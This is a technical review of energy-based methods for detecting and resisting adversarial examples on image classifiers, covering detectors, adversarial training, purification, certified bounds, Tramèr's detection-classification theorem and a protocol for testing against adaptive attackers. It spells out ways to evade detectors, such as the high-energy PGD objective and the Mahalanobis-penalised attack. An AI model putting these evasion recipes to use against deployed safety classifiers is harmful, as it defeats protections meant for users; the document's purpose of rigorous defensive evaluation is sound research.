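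The paper also presents the results as transfer from gradient-based attacks to gradient-free ones, and counts APGD as gradient-free. But APGD uses gradients, so the results on Square, which doesn't, are better evidence of this transfer.

Detectors transferred well between models. Those trained with a MobileNet-V2, a ResNet-18 or a VGG16 as the source scored 96% to 98% on FGSM and on PGD with a limit on the largest change, even when the attacks targeted a different network. They scored 74% to 79% on Carlini-Wagner, Square and APGD. A detector trained on Tiny ImageNet did about as well on CIFAR-100 after the researchers reset its threshold with 200 clean CIFAR-100 images. With 200 images, the standard error of a 5% false-alarm rate is about 1.5 percentage points, so a builder should use more.

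Moitra and colleagues also measured an upper bound on how sharply each layer's output can change with the input. This bound, which corresponds to the slope in the calculation above, rose steeply as the energies moved apart. For an image and its attacked copy to reach their target energies in the last layer, the energy would have to rise by 2.2 over a distance of 8/255, a slope of about 70.

### A projection head on the classifier

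*Energy-Shaped Manifold Projections Enable Adversarial Detection*, presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, builds the detector into the classifier. An extra set of layers, the projection head, turns the network's features into a vector, and the energy is the vector's squared length. The classification head learns from the usual loss, while the projection head learns to give clean images short vectors and adversarial examples long ones.

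The paper compares two kinds of loss for raising the energy of adversarial examples. A hinge loss such as max(0, m − E) stops pushing an example's energy up once it passes the margin m, while a softplus loss, log(1 + exp(m − E)), keeps pushing weakly. If the margin is 5 and the energy is 7, the hinge loss is zero and the softplus loss is 0.13.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 with one of its ten classes held out as a source of natural outliers. The head detected both FGSM and PGD examples, although the classifier remained easy to fool. These two attacks are so similar that the result is only weak evidence that the head would detect FAB or Carlini-Wagner examples. The head rejected few of the natural outliers. The binary-classifier view predicts this, since an unaltered photograph from the held-out class has no perturbation, and nothing in the training would give it a high energy. Detecting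 natural outliers as well requires adding them to the training or using a second score.

The choice of normalisation layers also affected the result, because feature statistics have to match between training and testing. Moitra and colleagues similarly found larger energy gaps in detectors without batch normalisation.

### Perturbing the outliers instead

Both of these methods train on altered clean images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure* (Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier, CVPR workshop, 2025) perturbs outliers instead. Its method addresses attacks that make an outlier look clean, but it does not train the network to recognise an altered clean image, such as a picture of a cat.

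At each training step, they move every outlier x towards lower energy:

x̂ = x − ε sign(∇E(x))

The network then trains on x̂ with the loss from Outlier Exposure, which pushes the class probabilities of outliers towards uniform. Flatter probabilities mean higher energy as long as the mean logit stays the same. (The paper's printed formula for this loss has the wrong sign. Minimising it as printed would make predictions on outliers more confident.)

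Botschen and colleagues fine-tuned WideResNets for ten epochs. As outliers, they used about 10,000 deliberately unrealistic images from BigGAN, an image generator trained only on the clean data. The step size ε was 0.5, about 16 times the usual limit of 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The table gives the AUROC of the energy score, averaged over eight sets of unperturbed outliers, including two kinds of noise.

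| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.9% | 81.8% |
| Outlier Exposure | 93.8% | 84.4% |
| Outlier Exposure with random noise | 96.6% | 91.1% |
| Adversarial outlier exposure | 96.8% | 93.7% |

Adding random noise to the outliers, rather than adversarial perturbations, achieved almost all of the improvement over plain Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-10 and nearly three quarters of it on CIFAR-100. The adversarial direction therefore matters mainly on CIFAR-100, the harder dataset. Accuracy on clean images fell slightly, from 94.6% to 94.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.5% to 74.8% on CIFAR-100.

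To test robustness, the researchers perturbed the test outliers with a single FGSM step towards confident predictions. The new detector performed well above chance at every step size up to 1.0, whereas plain Outlier Exposure fell below chance on some sets once the step size exceeded 0.75. But this attack closely resembles the one used in training, and one large step is much weaker than many small ones, like the 40 PGD steps in the test by Stoica and colleagues. Training with PGD instead of FGSM worsened detection of natural outliers, so using a stronger attack in training isn't a simple fix.

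Botschen and colleagues also tried perturbing clean images to raise their energy and training the network to keep it low. They dropped this because it made performance significantly worse.

### Making the energy low and flat

Ordinary adversarial training flattens the energy as a side effect. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* proposes joint energy adversarial training (JEAT), which aims for flatness directly. It extends JEM, the model that learns both to classify images and to estimate their density. The attack in training raises E(x, y), which is minus the logit of the correct class y. One update takes a clean image, perturbs it with a single step of this attack, and draws a sample from the model with Langevin steps. The loss has two parts:

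[E(x_adv, y) − E(x_adv)] + [E(x_adv) − E(sample)]

The first term is the cross-entropy on the adversarial example, and the second is JEM's likelihood term with the adversarial example in place of the clean image. E(x_adv) cancels when the two are added, which leaves E(x_adv, y) − E(sample). Training therefore raises the correct logit on attacked images and raises the energy of the model's own samples. Because E(x) is never higher than E(x, y), training also holds down the energy of the attacked images, which is the opposite of what layer-wise energy separation does.

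The paper measures flatness with the score-matching loss and treats lower values as a better fit to the data. For E(x), an ordinary classifier scored 23.08, an adversarially trained one 3.12, JEM 1.44 and JEAT 0.15. A perfectly flat energy would score zero, and one that fitted the data density would score below zero. The figures are therefore good evidence that JEAT flattens the energy, but not that it learns the density.

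Jiang and colleagues' energy-based joint distribution adversarial training (EB-JDAT) models clean images, attacked images and labels together. The method perturbs each clean image in five steps towards higher energy, within a limit of 8/255. It then adds three gradients: JEM's likelihood gradient for clean images, a gradient that shrinks the energy difference between clean and attacked images, and the gradient of the cross-entropy for classification under attack. The average energy difference between clean and attacked images fell to 0.89, slightly lower than with TRADES.

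The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255. AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if none of its attacks causes a misclassification. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, LAS-AWP had the highest AutoAttack accuracy of the adversarial training methods that didn't use generated training images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
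|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.10% | 0.06% | 0% |
| JEM | 92.90% | 6.11% | 4.28% |
| JEAT | 85.16% | 30.55% | 28.43% |
| LAS-AWP | 87.74% | 60.16% | 55.52% |
| EB-JDAT | 90.37% | 68.76% | 66.12% |

JEAT is far more robust than JEM but well behind adversarial training, and its clean accuracy is also lower. EB-JDAT has the best robust accuracy in the table, although its paper describes the 68.76% as an AutoAttack result in the introduction and lists it under PGD in the results table. On CIFAR-100, EB-JDAT reached 68.32% on clean images and 35.57% under AutoAttack. Training it on CIFAR-10 took about 67 hours on one GPU. Jiang and colleagues estimate 1,438 hours for a method that adds a million generated images to adversarial training and reaches 63.35% under AutoAttack.

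Aligning the energies may explain little of this gain. In a version built on another JEM variant, the full method reached 64.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. Using only the cross-entropy gradient, it reached 62.96%, over seven points more than LAS-AWP, although that training run collapsed at epoch 41. The energy terms stabilized training and improved the generated images, but something else in the setup must account for most of the robustness.

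Results in the supplement also raise doubts about the robust accuracy. Under the FAB attack, the classifier kept 90.52% accuracy, about the same as on clean images, even though other attacks in the collection fooled it on more than a quarter of the images. FAB may therefore have received misleading gradients or failed to run properly.

In the other result, PGD examples made for a different, adversarially trained classifier reduced EB-JDAT's accuracy to 39.06%, while a direct PGD attack left it at 64.88%. An attacker who knows the model could use the same transferred images, so the best direct attack should be at least as strong. If both tests used the same perturbation limit, the direct attack was too weak and the true robust accuracy is at most about 39%. TRADES shows the same reversal, with 22.57% under transfer and 56.10% under direct attack, so a larger limit in the transfer test is a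 likely explanation. Jiang and colleagues' other checks for misleading gradients looked normal. For example, accuracy fell to 2.29% when they raised the limit to 32/255.

### Repairing the input before classification

JEM's developers suggested running a few Langevin steps from the input and classifying the result. They reasoned that adversarial examples lie in regions of low density, so a short chain should move them to a more likely image nearby. Whether this works depends on how the energy was trained. Beadini and Masi found that PGD lowers the energy an ordinary classifier assigns to an image, so lowering that energy further would not lead back to the clean image.

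The developers tested JEM on 300 CIFAR-10 images, using zero, one or ten sampling steps to refine each input. The PGD attacker could compute gradients through these steps. Noise in the steps makes predictions vary, so the attack targeted the average of five runs. JEM was more robust than an ordinary classifier even without refinement, and each increase in the number of steps made it more robust. Adversarial examples made for the version without refinement mostly failed against the versions with it. But for many perturbation sizes, JEM was less robust than adversarially trained classifiers, and attacking versions with more sampling steps required too much computation.

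Later tests suggest that even the starting point was weak. The 6.11% for JEM in the table above comes from an evaluation of the published model at 8/255, apparently without refinement.

Other researchers separated the two tasks with adversarial purification, in which one model cleans the image and an ordinary classifier labels it. *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2024) traces this approach from long energy-based chains, which remove the perturbation while keeping the image's class, to short deterministic updates and then to diffusion models. A diffusion purifier adds noise to mask the perturbation, then removes both.

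A strong attack on a purifier needs the gradient through every cleaning step, which takes a lot of memory. Many evaluations therefore used an approximation called BPDA, which runs the purifier normally but computes the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, avoid the approximation. They store only the image after each step and recompute the rest, which doubles the running time but keeps memory use constant. The table gives accuracy on 510 CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation limit of 8/255, with predictions averaged over 50 purification runs.

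| Purifier | Clean images | Approximate gradients | Exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based, 1,500 Langevin steps | 84.51% | 49.80% | 6.08% |
| Diffusion, discrete steps | 90.79% | 76.47% | 35.48% |
| Diffusion, continuous time | 93.33% | 86.08% | 41.76% |

The energy-based purifier loses almost all its apparent robustness when attacked with exact gradients. Its original evaluation used approximate gradients and reported 54.9%. To compute exact gradients, Du and colleagues had to retrain the model with a smoother activation function, so they attacked a slightly different network, but the two versions performed similarly under the approximate attack. The defence also requires a lot of computation, since 50 runs of 1,500 steps take 75,000 gradient computations per image.

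Diffusion purifiers do much better but are still less robust than adversarial training, which reached 50% to 56% accuracy under AutoAttack in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) had already found a similar gap for a purifier with short deterministic updates. The purifier's accuracy under attack was 33.7%, while the paper notes that standard adversarial training can reach over 40%, with 86% on clean images.

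*PurSAMERE* (2026), a new purifier, reports 67.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel, and 84.6% on clean images. That evaluation used BPDA, which approximates gradients, so the 67.9% could fall considerably under exact gradients. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that the approximation works badly on diffusion purifiers because they alter even clean images substantially. It also finds that purification seldom restores the original input and mostly smooths the perturbation. *A Provable Energy-Guided Test-Time Defense* (2026) extends energy-guided defences to models that process images and text together.

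### Choosing among the three

If the system can refuse suspicious inputs, training a detector is the option that takes the least compute. Layer-wise energy separation takes an hour or two to train and leaves the classifier unchanged. The builder should train on several kinds of attack and keep at least one very different kind, such as FAB, for testing. The detection rates above apply only to attackers who ignore the detector. Detecting natural outliers still requires a separate score, and if attackers may disguise those outliers, adversarial outlier exposure is a reasonable addition.

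If the system has to answer every input, adversarial training is the better choice, because a detector can't supply the correct label. Adversarial training takes longer and lowers clean accuracy somewhat, and *NADD* (2026) adds that the network is less robust to attacks unlike those in training. The energy will no longer flag most of the attacks that still succeed. Botschen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which adversarial training weakened the detection of natural outliers, so the builder has to measure outlier detection again on the retrained network.

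Purification makes sense mainly when nobody can retrain the classifier and the extra computation for each input is acceptable. The results with exact gradients favour a diffusion model over an energy-based one. The diffusion model's training data should resemble the classifier's. With a diffusion purifier trained on photographs of food, accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images was only 7.65%.

A builder can also combine a robust classifier with a separate detector. This avoids the conflict described at the start of this section, because flattening the classifier's energy does not affect the slope of the detector's energy. None of these studies tested the combination, and it may add little against attacks like FAB, whose small perturbations barely change the detector's energy.

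## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

PGD optimizes the perturbation only against the classifier, so any change in the energy is a side effect. A detector can therefore catch every attack on a fixed list and still fail against an attacker who knows how it works, because that attacker can control the energy as well as the label. An adaptive attack does this by including the detector in its objective.

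Energy is as easy to steer as the classifier's loss. It is a smooth function of the logits, and its gradient with respect to the pixels is

∇E(x) = −Σ p_k ∇f_k(x)

where f_k is the logit of class k and p_k its probability. One backward pass through the network computes this gradient. Against a detector that flags only high energies, ordinary PGD already does much of the work, since it tends to lower the energy. A detector that also flags low energies forces the attacker to add one term.

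### Steering the energy

Beadini and Masi designed such an attack, high-energy PGD, to defeat their own detector of low energies. Each step climbs

loss + λE(x)

The loss equals E(x, y) − E(x), so adding λE(x) gives E(x, y) + (λ − 1)E(x). Ordinary PGD has λ = 0, and the −E(x) term lowers the energy. At λ = 1 that term vanishes and the attack only lowers the correct logit. Beadini and Masi used λ = 1.2, which also pushes the energy up slightly.

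In the earlier example, a clean image has logits 8, 1 and 0 and an energy of −8. Ordinary PGD ranks the logits 2, 15 and 1, with a loss of 13, above 2, 8 and 1, with a loss of 6. The new objective reverses this ranking, with values of −5.0 for the first set and −3.6 for the second. The second set still gives the wrong label, but its energy is −8, the same as that of the clean image.

On Imagenette, the energies of clean and attacked images largely overlapped, and the average energy hardly changed as the number of steps rose to 40. Accuracy still fell from 84% to 14% at the smallest nonzero number of steps plotted, then to 1% and zero at the next two points. Ordinary PGD had reached 8% and zero at the first two of these points, so the attacker needed only a few extra steps to evade the detector. Because the energies overlap, a second threshold doesn't help. The attacker must choose λ with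 some care, since too large a value would push energies above the clean range.

Detectors that don't use the network's outputs have the same weakness. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) presents a statistic computed from the image alone. According to the paper, an attacker who minimises this statistic can bring it close to its clean value, but the attack then succeeds less often or needs a larger perturbation.

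Judging inputs in batches makes evasion harder. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared the features of a batch of queries with those of clean images, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. On CIFAR-10, a statistic measuring how widely the features spread flagged every batch of ten PGD images, but only 18.6% of such batches once the attack also minimised that statistic. Combining it with a measure of how features react to random noise raised this to 81.8%, and to 99.8% for batches of twenty. An attacker can also avoid detection by mixing adversarial images with clean ones. When 80% of a batch of fifty was clean, the combined test flagged only 35.0% of batches, even though the PGD attack was not designed to evade the detector.

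### Large changes that keep the label

An attacker can also make an image unrecognisable to people while the classifier still gives it the original label. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, lowered the loss of the correct label while keeping each image at least a set Euclidean distance from the original. At a distance of 12 on CIFAR-10, the images looked like coloured noise, but a ResNet-18 still gave all of them their original labels with almost full confidence. Five volunteers recognised 9% of them, compared with 85% of the clean images. The pilot was small, with 23 judgements at this distance, but the drop is too large to be chance.

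For comparison, changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it by a Euclidean distance of only 1.74. These images resemble outliers that the detector misses more than they resemble ordinary adversarial examples. The label is nominally right, but a person can see nothing in the image to support it, so an operator would want the detector to flag the image.

With thresholds set for 5% false alarms, energy and softmax confidence flagged 0% of the altered images at every distance from 1 to 16, while Mahalanobis distance flagged 100%. The images' features had moved far from those of clean images, but their logits looked like those of a very clear picture. Lowering the loss on the correct label usually raises the largest logit, so the energies were probably low rather than high. A lower threshold might have caught some of these images, but Borji does not report one, and the attacker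 could counter it with a term like Beadini and Masi's.

The advantage of Mahalanobis distance disappeared once the attacker took it into account. Borji changed the objective to

loss of the correct label + λ × Mahalanobis distance

and kept the images at a distance of about 12 from the originals. With λ = 0.001, detection fell from 100% to 0%, and the classifier still kept the label of every image. Up to λ = 0.02, the attack kept the label at least 99% of the time. Only larger values made the two goals conflict, with 77% success at λ = 0.05.

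A second detector, fitted to different clean images, also flagged none of the altered ones. The attacker therefore needs to know the kind of detector but not its parameters. The distance computed at an earlier layer caught 22% of images altered to evade the last layer's distance, but an attack on both layers reduced that to 0%. Evasion was just as easy on an adversarially trained classifier. Mahalanobis distance was weaker on a vision transformer, where it caught only 43% of images before the attacker adapted.

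One variant estimates a separate covariance matrix for each class. When its threshold was set on the images used to fit the matrices, it flagged 100% of the adapted images for every λ, but also 77% of new clean images. The matrices had fitted their training images too closely, which made the threshold too low. When the threshold was set on other clean images, the false-alarm rate was 4% and the variant detected none of the adapted images. A detector that flags nearly everything will look robust to any attack, so a test has to report the false-alarm rate on clean inputs used neither to fit the detector nor to set its threshold.

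### Outliers perturbed to look clean

Karunanayake and colleagues define a robust outlier detector as one whose answer stays correct under every perturbation within a given limit, for both clean inputs and outliers. Using PGD tests, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio showed that an ordinary energy score falls far short of this standard.

The margin loss gives little reason to expect better, because it does not limit how steeply the energy can fall near a training outlier. Suppose an outlier has an energy of −5, the upper margin, and the threshold is −20. The attacker has to lower the energy by 15 without changing any colour value by more than 8/255, or 0.031, which requires an average slope of about 480. PGD has pushed the energies of ordinary CIFAR-100 classifiers down to around −50.

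The closest evidence comes from a one-step attack by Botschen and colleagues, which defeated Outlier Exposure on some sets of outliers but did not defeat their own method, which trains on perturbed outliers. An energy-based detector trained with a margin still needs to be tested against a many-step attack before anyone relies on it to detect perturbed outliers.

### What adversarial training gains

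*Learning to Verify* measures the benefit of adversarial training under stronger attacks, though on altered clean images rather than outliers. The method leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network, the verifier, on images that fool the classifier and challenge the verifier. The detection score is one minus the probability the verifier assigns to the classifier's prediction. Training used seven steps of PGD at a limit of 8/255. The tests used either 80 steps of PGD or 160 steps of a Carlini-Wagner attack, each aimed at both networks together. STL-10, in the last two rows, is another ten-class photograph dataset.

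| Data | Attack | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 8/255 | 79.1% | 21.5% | 38.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner, length 3.0 | 64.5% | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| SVHN | PGD, 8/255 | 80.8% | 24.8% | 41.7% |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner, length 3.0 | 71.5% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| STL-10 | PGD, 8/255 | 79.9% | 29.0% | 46.9% |
| STL-10 | Carlini-Wagner, length 3.0 | 87.9% | 47.2% | 62.0% |

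Under PGD, the verifier catches much more than the 5% of attacks that random alarms would catch, but it misses more than half. According to the paper, it does substantially better than detectors based on confidence or features when the attacker targets each of them directly. Two attacks not used in training, APGD and a version of AutoAttack refined against the detector, gave almost the same results as PGD. All three attacks are closely related and have the same limit, so this is only modest evidence that the results generalize.

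Against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, the verifier catches fewer images than random alarms would. This failure is not visible in the AUROC of 64.5%, because most attacked images score somewhat higher than typical clean ones but stay below the threshold.

The size of the perturbation probably explains part of the failure. A length of 3.0 is well above 1.74, the most that a limit of 8/255 allows on CIFAR-10 or SVHN. STL-10 images are 96 by 96 pixels, so the same limit allows a length of up to 5.2 at full size, and on STL-10 the verifier does better against Carlini-Wagner than against PGD. A detector trained with one perturbation size and one measure of distance needs separate tests with others.

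### What a certificate guarantees

A failed attack shows only that one search found no successful perturbation. Certified detection computes a bound that holds for every perturbation within the limit. The simplest method passes ranges of values through the network. If a unit computes 2a − b + 3c from three pixel values and each can change by up to 0.031, its output can change by at most 6 × 0.031, or about 0.19. The next layer takes these ranges as its inputs, and the process repeats up to the logits.

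If u_k is the resulting upper limit for the logit of class k, the energy of the perturbed input satisfies

E(x + δ) ≥ −log Σ exp(u_k)

For example, an outlier with logits of 2, 1 and 0 has an energy of −2.4. If no perturbation within the limit can raise any logit by more than 3, its energy cannot fall below about −5.4. A detector that flags energies above −8 will therefore flag this outlier under any perturbation within the limit. For a clean input, the guarantee must be that its energy stays below the threshold, and it is computed from the lower limits of the logits.

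These bounds are usually loose. If a layer subtracts one unit from another and both rise with the same pixel, the real changes cancel, but the calculation adds their ranges. After many layers, the bound for an ordinary network is too wide to be useful. Training therefore has to keep the ranges narrow, which restricts the network and tends to reduce accuracy. A certificate covers only the inputs it was computed for and the stated measure and size of perturbation. It doesn't guarantee that a new kind of outlier will have high energy.

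*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives figures for a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues. For 37% of CIFAR-10 images, the detector provably labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every perturbed copy within 8/255. At 16/255, the share is 32%. The best robust classifiers score much higher in attack tests, but those scores can fall when someone finds a better attack.

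### Why robust detection implies robust classification

Tramèr proves that any detector robust to perturbations of size up to ε can be turned into a classifier robust to perturbations of size up to ε/2. Robust detection is therefore closer in difficulty to robust classification than it seems. High detection rates may look plausible even where classifiers do poorly, because refusing to answer seems much easier than finding the correct label.

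He counts a detector as robust on an image if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every copy within ε. Suppose an attacker has altered the clean image x by at most ε/2, giving x̂. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts the image, output its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that image.
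3. If there is no such image, output a random label.

An image found in the second step is at most ε/2 from x̂, which is at most ε/2 from x, so it lies within ε of x by the triangle inequality. The detector accepts it and is robust at that distance, so its label is correct. The same reasoning covers the first step. The procedure never reaches the third step for such an x̂, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x.

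A detector that is robust on 90% of images at 8/255 therefore yields a classifier that is robust on at least 90% at 4/255. The argument resembles one about error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an input whenever the classifier gives a different label to some image within ε/2 of it, so it also rejects clean images on which the classifier is not robust. The certified results fit this relation closely. The certified detector covers 37% of images at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255, while a certified classifier covers 39% and 33% at half those sizes.

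### Checking a strong claim

The theorem gives a quick plausibility check. A lower bound on the detector's claimed robust accuracy is

100% − false alarms − missed attacks − classification errors

A detector's claimed error rates imply a classifier with a certain accuracy under attack at half the perturbation size, which can be compared with the best known classifier at that size. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any then known. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 20% false alarms, 19% missed attacks and 5% classification errors at a Euclidean limit of 4. These rates imply a classifier with at least 56% accuracy under attack at a limit of 2, where the best classifier he knew of reached 10%. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks but treated the results as if they covered all attacks.

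The check can be applied to Beadini and Masi's energy detector, which missed 1.62% of PGD images at 8/255 and raised false alarms on 1.62% of clean ones. If those rates held against every attack at that limit, they would imply a classifier with almost 87% robust accuracy at 4/255, even if the original classifier mislabelled 10% of clean images. The best result in 2021 without additional training data was about 79%. Beadini and Masi did not claim robustness to every attack, and their high-energy PGD attack shows that the detector lacks it.

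The search in the check's second step is practically impossible for a neural network, so the theorem does not supply a usable classifier. It also does not prove that a surprising detector is wrong. Tramèr's case for scepticism also depends on evidence that robust classifiers are limited by data rather than computation. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but carrying that accuracy over to new images is difficult. This part of the argument would fail if someone found a way to make classifiers robust with extra computation at test time.

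A detector may legitimately beat the best classifier at the same perturbation size, so only a comparison with a classifier at half that size is informative. The proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and the usual way of measuring an adversarial patch does not. The calculation also cannot be done for a paper that reports only an AUROC.

The theorem doesn't cover perturbed outliers, for a different reason. Under the definition by Karunanayake and colleagues, the detector must label each perturbed input as clean or outlier, with no third option. This is robust classification with two classes at the full perturbation size, so the theorem's factor of two doesn't apply.

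### A test protocol

A convincing test tries as hard as possible to break the detector. Six steps cover the main ways in which tests go wrong:

1. State what the attacker knows. *GeoDetect* (2026) specifies that its attacker knows the model, the kind of detector, the score and the rule for setting the threshold, but not the batch of clean images used for comparison in the final test. The strictest assumption is that the attacker knows everything except random numbers drawn at test time.
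2. Attack the classifier and the detector together. An attack succeeds only if the label is wrong and the detector accepts the image, so the tester should try several weights for the two goals. For perturbed outliers, the score alone is the target.
3. Give the attacker access to every step of the system. If it refines inputs with Langevin steps or a purifier, the attack needs exact gradients through those steps and an average over their noise. Approximate gradients had made the energy-based purifier that Du and colleagues tested look far more robust than it was.
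4. Vary the objective, the measure of distance and the number of steps. The tester should add steps and random starting points until the success rate stops rising, and count an image as safe only if it survives every attack.
5. Check for masked gradients, which are gradients that are zero or misleading even though the score can still change.
6. Set the threshold on separate clean inputs before the attack, and report the share of successful attacks caught at that false-alarm rate.

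Some recent papers take the second step from the start. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) base their final evaluation of *GraphRectify*, a method for moving a detector to a new classifier, on four attacks that target the classifier and detector jointly.

Masked gradients leave signs. One large step may succeed more often than many small ones, images made for another network may fool the system more often than a direct attack, or an attack that uses no gradients may do better than one that does. The success rate should also approach 100% as the limit on the size of the perturbation grows, because with no limit the attacker could replace the image with a clean photograph of another class. If the rate levels off below 100%, the attack is failing for technical reasons.

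*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) handles the false-alarm rate with unusual care. It sets the detector's threshold on 50,000 clean images, with a rule that leaves at most a 5% chance that the true rate exceeds 0.1%. The detector raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 other clean images and caught 99.97% of successful PGD attacks. The false-alarm rate is well supported, but all the reported attacks target only the classifier, so the detection rate doesn't apply to an attacker who knows the detector.

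### The protocol applied to *TriScore*

*TriScore* combines three signals from an ImageNet classifier. The first is the energy after subtracting the average logits of clean images. The second estimates how easily the prediction could change, and the third measures how much the class probabilities change when the image is flipped or cropped. *TriScore* uses all three because an input that keeps one signal normal may still disturb another.

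The paper states clearly that its main results come from ten attacks on the classifier in which the attacker does not optimise the detection score. The table gives the average over those attacks. Its last column is the share of clean images rejected by a *TriScore* threshold that catches 95% of attacked images.

| Network | Energy, AUROC | *TriScore*, AUROC | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
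| ResNet-50 | 54.6% | 62.1% | 88.6% |
| RegNet | 70.3% | 72.0% | 71.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 59.6% | 63.1% | 84.1% |
| Swin-T | 59.4% | 65.9% | 80.0% |

On every network, *TriScore* had the highest average AUROC of the 16 methods compared. But a system that rejects over 70% of clean images is unusable, so at any practical threshold most attacks would go undetected, even those not designed to evade the detector.

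The joint attack in the second step is the decisive test. The paper includes one, with a threshold that accepts 95% of separate clean images, and reports that the detector is not robust to it. The attacked images also often evaded detection by the plain energy score, softmax confidence and the largest logit, although the attack did not target those scores.

The three signals probably protect so little because an attacker can satisfy all of them at once. A confident wrong prediction has low energy and lies far from the decision boundary. To make it stable as well, the attacker only has to include the flipped and cropped versions of the image when computing the gradient.

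The range of attacks is broad, but the strength of some is uncertain. *TriScore* reports an AUROC of 49.4% for the energy score of a ResNet-50 under PGD at 4/255, while Lorenz and colleagues measured 0.12% for the same type of network at the same limit. Their FGSM results are close, at 73.5% and 74.4%, so the difference probably comes from how they ran PGD. Readers can judge such figures only if the paper reports the number of steps, the step size and the share of attacks that fooled the classifier.

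The paper suggests combining the three signals in random or non-differentiable ways as a future defence. Such defences would fail the check for masked gradients. Hiding the gradient does not remove the altered images that score as normal, and an attacker can still search for them by averaging over the randomness or using a smooth approximation.
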